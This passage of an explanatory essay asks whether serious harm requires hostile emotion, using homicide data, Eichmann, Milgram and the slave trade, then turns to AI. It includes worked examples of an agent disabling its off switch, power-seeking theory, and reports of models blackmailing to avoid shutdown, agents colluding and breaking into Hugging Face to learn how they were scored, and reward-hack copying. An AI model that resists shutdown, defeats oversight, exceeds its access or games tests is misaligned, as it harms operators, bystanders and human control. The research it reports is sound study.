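These figures are good evidence that anger is a common cause of killing, but weaker evidence of how common, because many killings are unexplained (last column). Arguments caused about 30% of American killings in 2024 if none of the unexplained ones began with an argument, and 74% if all of them did.

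Planned killings could be more common among the unexplained cases, which are probably not a random sample. A man who stabs his brother at a party is often still there when the police arrive, while a gunman who shoots a witness may never be found.

The categories also describe circumstances rather than motives. An argument over a drug debt might end in a shooting because somebody lost his temper, or because the dealer wanted his other customers to pay on time. Police forces also seem to use the categories differently. The California Department of Justice's *Homicide in California 2025* (2026) attributes 19.8% of explained killings to gangs and 3.5% to rape, robbery or burglary. OpenCrime's *Who Are the Victims?* reproduces national figures for 2024 in which gang killings make up about 4% of the explained total and robbery 3%. California may have more gang killings than other states, but differences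 in recording could explain part of the gap.

Organised crime is more important worldwide. According to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023), nearly 40% of homicides are connected to crime, mostly to organised crime and gangs. The study estimates that organised crime killed about 700,000 people from 2015 to 2021, roughly as many as armed conflict did. Criminal groups often kill to control an illegal market, which is a business motive, but their members also kill for revenge or to defend their honour. Nobody knows how many of the 700,000 deaths resulted from each motive.

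### Thirty-nine people in a lorry

In October 2019, 39 Vietnamese migrants suffocated in a sealed lorry trailer on their way to Essex. The smugglers packed them in for money and had no reason to want them dead. More people died on that journey than in all the thefts and other crimes for gain that the ONS counted in the year to March 2025.

The share of killings that come from quarrels depends on whether we count incidents or deaths. If nine men each kill one person in a pub fight and a smuggler kills 39 people in a lorry, quarrels account for 90% of the incidents but only 19% of the deaths. In an ordinary year the two counts give similar answers, because most homicides have one victim. The 522 deaths in England and Wales came from 508 incidents, and the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives 15,522 victims in 14,365 incidents. But a single case with many victims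 can change the ranking of causes. The ONS figures for the year to March 2003 include 173 patients of the doctor Harold Shipman, who never explained why he killed them.

Counting victims instead of incidents doesn't always increase the share of harm attributed to cold motives, since a bomber acting for a cause can also kill dozens of people at once. But a motive behind few incidents can still account for a large share of the deaths, and this matters most for harm on the scale of wars and genocides.

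### Was Eichmann a bureaucrat?

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, and in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) she described a man who spoke in clichés and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. She thought he was neither a monster nor a fanatical antisemite. Apart from being keen to advance his career, she wrote, "he had no motives at all". She called this "the banality of evil".

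Arendt's account implies that Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, hardly hated his victims, but he was on trial for his life and it suited him to look like a minor official. *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), by the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth, compares his testimony with what he wrote and said in Argentina, when he felt safe. Her sources include recordings and transcripts of his 1957 conversations with Willem Sassen, a journalist who had served in the SS. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he was a careful bureaucrat but also a fanatical fighter for his people. He said he would have been satisfied only if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted.

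Eichmann had an audience in Argentina too, and may have wanted to impress it. But his conduct during the war fits Stangneth's account better than Arendt's. Late in 1944, when his superior Heinrich Himmler wanted to stop the deportations from Hungary, Eichmann tried to continue them. Arendt knew this and explained it by his devotion to Hitler's wishes, which he treated as law, but that devotion is itself a kind of motive.

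So Eichmann is a poor example of cold harm and a good example of Baumeister's idealist. Arendt's description may still fit many people who worked under men like him, such as the clerks who drew up timetables for the deportation trains. Those clerks could do their jobs without hating anyone, but the trains ran only because other people wanted to kill the passengers.

Nazi propaganda gives some evidence about how indifference and hatred worked together. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of propaganda from 1927 to 1945, found that propagandists increasingly denied that Jews could feel in the years before the Holocaust. After the killing began, they described Jews more as people who planned and schemed. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats may have done less to make Nazi officials hate them than to make other Germans stop caring. The propaganda study fits this suggestion,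 but it can't show what readers felt.

### Milgram's volunteers

The psychologist Stanley Milgram began his experiments at Yale in the year of Eichmann's trial. He told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

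Milgram's volunteers do not seem to have been cruel. Many of them sweated and trembled, and when Milgram let volunteers choose the voltage, only one in 40 used the highest. Obedience fell as the victim got closer, to 40% when he was in the same room and 30% when volunteers had to force his hand onto a metal plate. His distress apparently restrained people, but often not enough to stop them. Milgram thought they obeyed because they had come to see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will.

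Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that the volunteers carried on because they identified with the experimenter and believed the research was worthwhile. They point out that the fourth prompt, the one most clearly an order, hardly works. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, everyone who heard that prompt refused to continue.

By then, though, those people had already refused three times, so they were the most reluctant. In 2014, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem by giving each participant only one kind of prompt. People went further when the prompt appealed to the importance of the science than when it ordered them to go on. But the task was to choose insulting words for groups of people, which is much milder than giving someone electric shocks.

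There is also evidence against Haslam and Reicher's explanation. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied 91 recordings of interviews that Milgram's staff held immediately after the sessions. The obedient volunteers seldom said they had obeyed because they believed in science. Many said they hadn't thought the other man was really being harmed.

Haslam and Reicher may be right about some volunteers and Milgram about others. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the volunteers resembled very mild idealists, who served a cause they thought was good. Under either explanation, the volunteers didn't need to feel hostile towards the man they thought they were shocking. They did show emotion, but the strongest feeling they showed was distress, which gave them a reason to stop.

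### Sugar and the *Zong*

The Atlantic slave trade is a clear example of enormous harm with profit as a leading motive. From the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and about 1.8 million of them died on the way. Investors in Liverpool could profit without ever seeing an enslaved person.

In 1781, the British slave ship *Zong* overshot Jamaica because of a navigational error. Over several days, the crew threw about 130 Africans into the sea alive. They said they were running out of water, but the ship reached Jamaica with water to spare. The insurance covered cargo that a crew had to throw overboard to save the rest, but not slaves who died of disease. The owners claimed £30 for each person thrown overboard.

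A London jury decided that the insurers should pay. When the insurers asked for another trial, the judge, Lord Mansfield, said the jury had treated the case "the same as if horses had been thrown overboard". The court agreed to a new trial after hearing that it had rained before the crew killed the last group. No record shows that the new trial took place, and nobody stood trial for murder.

The captain died soon afterwards, so his motives are uncertain, and he may really have feared a shortage. But under either explanation, the killings were a means to something else. There is no sign that he would have drowned anyone if the ship had arrived on time with everybody healthy.

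Slavery is domination, but the hostility claim is about what people want, and a planter can dominate people because he wants to sell sugar. English planters in Barbados first relied on indentured servants from Britain and Ireland, and turned to enslaved Africans as slave labour became more profitable. Some masters plainly enjoyed their power as well. Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer in Jamaica, recorded in his diary punishments so degrading that they can't have been only about getting people to work.

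Racial contempt also made the slave trade easier to defend. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery produced racism rather than the other way round. Others think that prejudice against Africans came earlier and helped determine whom Europeans enslaved. In either case, contempt seems to have made it easier for slave traders to do what they already had a reason to do, roughly as dehumanisation did for the participants who imagined breaking a thumb for $2 million.

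### What the numbers can't settle

We can't calculate from the available data what share of deaths from serious harm came from hatred, moral conviction or greed. Homicide figures leave out most deaths in war. According to UNODC, homicide killed about 440,000 people a year from 2019 to 2021, while armed conflict killed 94,000 and terrorism 22,000. Conflict deaths then almost doubled in one year. People in the same war also have different motives. For example, a government may want territory while one of its soldiers wants revenge and another wants to go home.

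Deaths from corporate misconduct are often estimated with statistical models, so it makes little sense to rank them against murders that police have investigated individually. We also can't compare hatred with greed by comparing the death tolls of the Holocaust and the slave trade, because the Nazis also stole from the people they murdered, and nobody has a reliable count of how many Africans died before they reached the ships.

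The evidence shows that hostile and moral emotions are among the most common causes of violence between people, but that doesn't make them necessary causes. Smoking causes most lung cancer, yet people who have never smoked also get it. Similarly, quarrels are behind half the homicides in England and Wales, but the smugglers caused deaths without being driven by hostile or moral emotions.

These figures also don't support the weaker claim that harm without hostility is too rare to worry about. Robbery and other crimes for gain cause a small share of recorded homicides in rich countries, but the slave trade, also run for profit, lasted more than three centuries, and the law protected it for most of that time. A person with no temper and no pride to wound would probably never kill anyone in a quarrel, but could still own a share in a slave ship such as the *Zong*.

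## Can goal pursuit alone lead an artificial agent to do serious harm?

Every human case of cold harm involves some feeling. The owner of a share in a slave ship, for example, presumably enjoyed the money. But theorists can describe an artificial agent that has no feelings and work out what it would do.

### A plant, a switch and a smell of gas

In decision theory, an agent chooses like this:

1. It lists the actions open to it.
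2. For each action, it lists the possible outcomes and how probable each one is.
3. It multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the action's expected score.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected score.

The expected score of an action *a* is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's score. This description doesn't include emotion. Some philosophers would deny that a score is a real motive, but the agent makes the same choice whether or not they are right.

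Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of making a batch of solvent overnight. The system scores 10 points if it finishes the batch and nothing if it doesn't. An operator will switch the plant off if she smells gas, and the system estimates a 0.3 chance that this will happen. It could disable the switch first, but doing so would take time and lower its score by 1 point.

| Action | Calculation | Expected score |
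|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Disable the switch | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Disable it, with a penalty of 3 for doing so | 10 − 1 − 3 | 6 |

Without the penalty, the system disables the switch, so on three nights in ten the operator presses a button that no longer works while gas drifts into the houses next door. The system is not hostile to her or the neighbours. If there were no chance of her using the switch, leaving it alone would score 10 and disabling it 9, so the system would leave it alone. The same test shows that the nephew was not hostile to his aunt.

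More generally, if *p* is the chance of being stopped, *V* the value of the task and *c* the value lost by disabling the switch, the system disables it whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. Here *pV* is 3 and *c* is 1, so any penalty above 2 for disabling the switch reverses the choice. The goal of finishing the batch drives the system, and the penalty restrains it as guilt or fear might restrain a person.

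A fixed penalty works only against gains up to a certain size. If the batch were worth 100 points, disabling the switch would gain 30, and the penalty would have to be more than 29.

The same plant can also do harm unrelated to the switch. Suppose the batch produces poisonous waste. Treating the waste would lower the system's score from 10 to 9.5, while pouring it into the river would leave the score at 10, so the system pours it into the river. People in a village downstream drink the water. The system would make the same choice if the village were ten times larger, because the score has no term for the village.

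The system didn't weigh the villagers' lives against the saving. We would assume that a manager who did the same thing had weighed them, and we would think him monstrous for it. Dennis Gioia's routine for recalls at Ford had a similar gap, but the sight of a burnt car could at least upset him. A penalty for disabling the switch wouldn't help the villagers, because the operator might notice nothing wrong until people fell ill.

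These hypothetical examples count against the claim that serious harm requires feeling, because an agent of this kind could do serious harm without feeling anything. They don't show how many goals would lead to harm, or whether anyone will build such an agent.

### The chess robot and the tax return

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a wide range of goals would lead to trouble. He called the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

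The main example in Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. He explains that an unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has reason to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying, it has reason to kill the roboticist, because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight ...". It also has reason to rob banks, because money would pay for chess books and tutors.

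Omohundro compares the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". Like a sociopath, the robot lacks restraint, but the comparison is otherwise misleading. The robot plans very well and does not get angry, unlike psychopathic offenders, who often lose their tempers and plan badly.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Pinker and LeCun rely on a very similar idea when they argue that intelligence doesn't make a machine domineering, but that idea also implies that intelligence wouldn't make a machine kind.

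His second thesis is instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five means that would help with almost any final goal: surviving, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. On his account, a machine could likewise resist being switched off because staying on serves its goal, without feeling any urge to survive.

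A slide from a talk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) reads, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In Scientific American, he wrote that a machine's wish to preserve itself would be a logical consequence of having a task, rather than something innate or put there by people. This directly answers Zador and LeCun's point about the survival instinct, because a robot doesn't need the instinct if it can work out that it can't fetch the coffee once it stops working.

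According to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, perhaps the most common reply from AI researchers is that people can always switch the machine off. That is true if the machine can't interfere with the switch, but if it can, the reply assumes that it won't.

Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those are. Suppose the solvent system's score depends on what people actually want. Finishing the batch is worth 10 on a safe night and −20 on a night with a gas leak, and the chance of a leak is 0.3. The system can't detect leaks, but the operator can, and she switches the plant off only if there is one. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 7, but disabling it is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 0, so the system does better by leaving her able to use it. This works only while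 the system relies on her judgement. If it became certain that tonight was safe, and still put the chance of her panicking at 0.3, the scores would go back to 7 for leaving the switch alone and 9 for disabling it.

### What "most reward functions" means

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about an idea that Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for informally. They used a standard model, the Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

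In a very small example, an agent can shut down for good, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in room A or room B. These three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, and an optimal agent stays on in the other four. If there were nine rooms instead of two, with a different reward for each end state, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the assignments.

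Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function, shuffling which states get which rewards, and counting how many of the shuffled versions make each action the best choice. They prove that, under certain conditions, if one action leads to a copy of everything another leads to, and perhaps more, then it is best under at least as many shuffled versions as the other.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive because a living player can reach more states,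 although hardly any of these functions resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't see the whole state in many real tasks and that trained systems rarely act optimally. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, whereas the theorem gives equal weight to every shuffled version of one. They conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

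### Would such an agent really go after power?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives a reason to think the tendency is weaker than Bostrom suggests. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some kinds of action than chance would predict. He finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her desires, and to choose actions that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and concludes that instrumental convergence supports Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

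Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. In the solvent example, *c* affects whether disabling the switch is worthwhile. If disabling it lost the system 4 points instead of 1, the system would leave the switch alone.

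This is a good objection to predicting a machine's behaviour from its intelligence alone. It applies less strongly to the solvent plant, because a company doesn't choose an agent's goals at random. It builds the agent to do a job, and most jobs require the agent to be switched on. Russell's argument depends only on the agent having such a job. However, companies also try to give their systems other goals, such as obeying the law, which a random sample of goals would seldom include.

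Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, doubt one of the biases that Gallow found. They argue that a rational agent has no general need to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. Even if they are right, the solvent system would still disable the switch, because the operator would be stopping its work rather than changing its goal.

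In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He agrees that power is useful for a very wide range of goals, but shows that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, controlling a harbour is more useful than controlling a valley to an agent that wants to ship grain, but less useful to one that wants to grow it. This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can do at least as well as any other, whatever its goal. The argument is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of extremely capable agents, and much less useful for ordinary ones.

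Tarsney was replying partly to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has since set out his doubts more fully. He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

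The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly shown the first. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorem tells us much about real agents. He scores helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either we can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible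 agent would treat its states as much the same. In the second case, counting states is a poor way to predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

Nothing in the theorem answers this well, and Turner and colleagues don't present the theorem as a forecast. But Russell's coffee argument doesn't rely on counting states, so Dreamland doesn't weaken it.

In Thorstad's bank example, he refrains from the robbery because his other values outweigh the money. An artificial agent would be safe for the same reason only if it had other values strong enough to outweigh its goal. Thorstad thinks language models probably understand morality well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this,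 it refused, saying that its aim would be to save lives.

That is some evidence that a modern system wouldn't take the instruction as literally as Russell's does, but it is weak evidence about what the system would do. Psychopathic prisoners can also tell moral wrongs from broken rules. The behaviour of AI systems at work is a better test than their answers to a hypothetical question.

Thorstad's argument is also about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but serious harm can be much smaller than that. For example, the solvent system could poison people on a street with gas without ruling anyone.

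### Systems that don't maximise anything

Few real AI systems write out a list of actions and add up expected scores. Gallow asks why a clever machine would need desires, since plenty of technology does useful work without wanting anything. Tarsney says that language models aren't very agent-like on their own, but that people can build them into larger systems that make and carry out plans.

Omohundro expected advanced systems to become maximisers because inconsistent agents are easy to exploit. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles for ever, paying for each trip and ending up no better off. But Bostrom notes that an inconsistent agent loses little if it never meets anyone who exploits it, and Tarsney is also sceptical of this kind of argument. There is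 no strong reason to think training must produce a maximiser.

The switch example doesn't need an optimal agent, though. Suppose the solvent system accepts the first plan it finds with an expected score of at least 8. It will reject leaving the switch alone, which scores 7, and accept disabling it, which scores 9. With a threshold of 6, it might do either. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later extended the power-seeking results to agents that settle for "good enough" and to some trained systems. He concluded that the results depend on how easily a change of goal redirects the process that selects the behaviour, and that they don't require optimality.

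If a system had no lasting goal, only a set of habits that included stopping when an operator told it to, the chance of being stopped would give it no reason to tamper with its off switch.

### Small jobs and new valves

Many jobs also give an agent little reason to do anything drastic. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, Gallow says, then developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only keep you waiting. She would usually have little reason to disable her off switch either. Suppose the milk is worth 10 points, there is a 0.01 chance that someone will switch her off on the way to the shop, and disabling the switch would lose her 1 point. Preventing the shutdown would gain her only 0.1 points on average, so she would do better to leave the switch alone.

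Bostrom thinks a limited goal may protect us less than it seems to. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then go on gathering resources to check that it had counted correctly. Each check would raise its expected score, though by a little less than the one before. Bostrom says this happens only if checking takes nothing off the score. If each check takes off even a small amount, the agent stops once the next one would take off more than it adds.

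An agent may also have a cooperative option that scores higher than the harmful one. Suppose the solvent system can give up 0.2 points to have a worn valve replaced, which cuts the chance of a leak, and so of a shutdown, from 0.3 to 0.05. Its expected score is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.2, or 9.3, more than the 9 it would get by disabling the switch, so it has the valve replaced, which also makes the neighbours safer.

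But it does this only because replacing the valve takes few points off its score. If the system found a way to disable the switch that lost it only half a point, it would do that instead, score 9.5 and leave the old valve in place. Bostrom makes the same point about a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits, then turn on them when circumstances changed. People couldn't tell from years of good behaviour whether an agent would do this.

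### Four conditions

For an artificial agent to do serious harm in this way, four things have to be true at the same time:

1. **Its goal conflicts with people's interests.** Finishing the batch does so only on nights when there is a leak. A conflict can come from careless instructions or from training, as when researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys and it came to collect keys instead.
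2. **It is capable enough.** The solvent system has to work out that the operator might stop it, and how to prevent her.
3. **It has the opportunity.** If the only switch is a breaker on the wall with no connection to the computer, the system can't disable it directly.
4. **Nothing restrains it enough.** A penalty of 3 would be enough here, and so would a second operator who checks the switch every hour.

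None of the conditions involves anger, ambition or any other feeling. If any one of them is not met, the operator's switch works and the neighbours are safe from the gas.

But the conditions aren't independent. A more capable system may find opportunities its designers missed, for example by emailing an electrician to have the breaker rewired. It may also find a way to stop the operator that the penalty doesn't cover, such as sending her home early.

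## What drove the AI systems that have already misbehaved?

The solvent system is imaginary, but real AI systems have cheated at their work and broken into another company's computers, and in simulations they have resorted to blackmail. Most were language models working as *agents*, meaning they could run programs or send emails without a person approving each step.

An AI agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, so researchers can read what it seemed to be after. One advantage over interviewing embezzlers in prison is that the agent writes before anyone has caught it. But the reasoning may leave out what determined the choice. Researchers get better evidence of a motive when they change one thing about the situation and the behaviour changes too.

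### Blackmail at an invented firm

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, published experiments on what they called agentic misalignment. They gave 16 models a harmless business goal and access to email at an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that has different goals. Other emails show that the executive is having an affair, but nobody suggests using the affair against him.

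Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs, in a version of the scenario that the researchers had adapted because o3 misunderstood the original. Some models also used blackmail when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals, and some leaked company secrets when there was a conflict but nobody planned to replace them. When there was neither a conflict over goals nor a planned replacement, the models did no harm, with one exception.

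This resembles the test for the nephew who poisoned his aunt. The models left the executive alone once he no longer stood in the way of anything, so they don't seem to have been hostile to him.

A result that Anthropic had reported a month earlier is harder to explain by the model's goal. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs of a similar scenario in which its replacement would share its values and be more capable. An agent that cared only about its goal should have welcomed that replacement. Perhaps the model doubted what it was told about the replacement, or perhaps training had given it a separate goal of staying in operation. It may also have been continuing a familiar story in which a machine fights back against being shut down.

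Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Lynch and colleagues largely agreed. The emails put the threat and the affair close together and left the model few honest ways to avoid replacement. A system trained on a lot of fiction might well treat the affair as a clue it is supposed to use. But Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested, which suggests it wasn't just playing along with an obvious test. This comparison relies on the model's own statements, though, and whatever made it take the emails seriously may also have made it more likely to act on them. At the time, the researchers knew of no such behaviour outside experiments.

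### Breaking in to learn how a test was marked

A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

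The fullest account of their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members and a contractor from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but without using the flaws they were supposed to use. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Many hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how this scorer worked. But OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

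METR had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
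| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts was the main motive for around 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, but hostility to Hugging Face isn't among the motives they list. One agent that had organised much of the earlier work on cheating also gave others jobs in the attack, but it seems to have lost interest when they found no connection between Hugging Face and the exercises. An agent would behave that way if the break-in were only a means to something else, though its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of its allotted budget.

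Many agents recognized that the attack was wrong and wrote that it was outside the scope of their task, but METR found that such concerns rarely made much difference. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another did refuse to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be manipulative. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

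All this is close to what the expected-score account predicts for an agent with a strong goal and weak restraints, but two things fit it less well. First, the agents' reasoning was full of excitement. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the messages. Second, some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from a risky experiment. One of them did what it called an "emotional check", noted that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, and decided that fairness to the others required it to do so anyway.

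Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, which makes their sacrifices less puzzling. Their excitement may have been only a writing style. The investigators didn't measure or alter anything inside the models, so they couldn't tell whether excitement made any agent more likely to join the attack.

### A teammate's cheat

It is also unclear how much the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The other agents may therefore have given it an excuse for what it was doing anyway, much as the techniques of neutralisation do for young offenders.

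An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a measure of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

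When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. That rose to 94% when they could see a record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, but when the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, though the effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

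Vaid considers whether agents copy an accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission or simply because the cheat gives them a method that works. Agents copied the same cheat much less often if it was marked as rejected or left unmarked in the record, which is good evidence for permission. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even without a cheat to copy, agents were more likely to cheat if they had read that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests (30 of 68, compared with 4 of 68).

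But a 68% copying rate is still high for a cheat that an audit has condemned, so the method seems to matter too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Sutherland thought that people learn both the methods and the attitudes of crime from associates in much this way. Neither explanation requires anything like an emotion, but Vaid didn't look for one, and cheating on a programming exercise isn't serious harm. Still, the rate of cheating in the experiments went from 7% to 94% while the goal stayed the same, so an agent's goal can be a poor guide to what it will do.

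### Desperate and calm

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people write differently when they are frightened or furious. A model that predicts this text well has to represent the writer's emotion somehow. An *emotion-like state* is an internal state that represents an emotion and affects what the model does, whether or not the model feels anything.

Researchers look for these states in a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers that changes with every word. They average the activity over many desperate sentences and over many calm ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a *direction*, and *steering* means adding it to the model's activity or subtracting it.

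In 2026, a researcher tried this on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, using a version of the blackmail scenario. The direction came from 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing the same situation in a desperate and a calm way. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 67% of runs. Steering it slightly towards calm reduced this to 13%, and steering it equally far towards desperation raised it to 80%.

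The study was very small. The percentages fit 15 runs per condition, which would mean blackmail in 10, 2 and 12 of them. The fall from 10 to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 10 to 12 easily could be. However, a fifth of the desperate runs were too incoherent to produce blackmail, so the effect of desperation may be larger than it looks.

The researcher also tried random directions to check whether any push would have the same effect. At twice the gentle strength, the random directions produced nothing but gibberish, while the calm direction eliminated blackmail and left most of the output coherent. The researcher didn't test random directions at the gentle strength, which had given the clearest result. The researcher was about 80% confident that the steering effect was real, but only about 50% confident that the emotional part of the direction caused it.

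Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2026 that desperation made blackmail more common in a Claude model and calm made it rarer. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered the model Qwen3-8B along three scales: how pleasant an emotion is, how intense it is and how much control it involves. They found that some emotions made the model safer. The effects didn't simply grow with the strength of the steering, so we can't assume that less emotion always means less harm.

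*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models tested. But its figures measure how strongly the intended emotion registered inside the model, which doesn't show that the model would do anything harmful.

A state that researchers can detect may also have little influence. In the Gemma experiment, a different direction helped predict whether the model was about to use blackmail, but steering along it hardly changed the outcome. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar result in a model's gambling. One direction distinguished settled bets from open ones, but steering along it left the typical wager unchanged.

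### Pain and the harmful button

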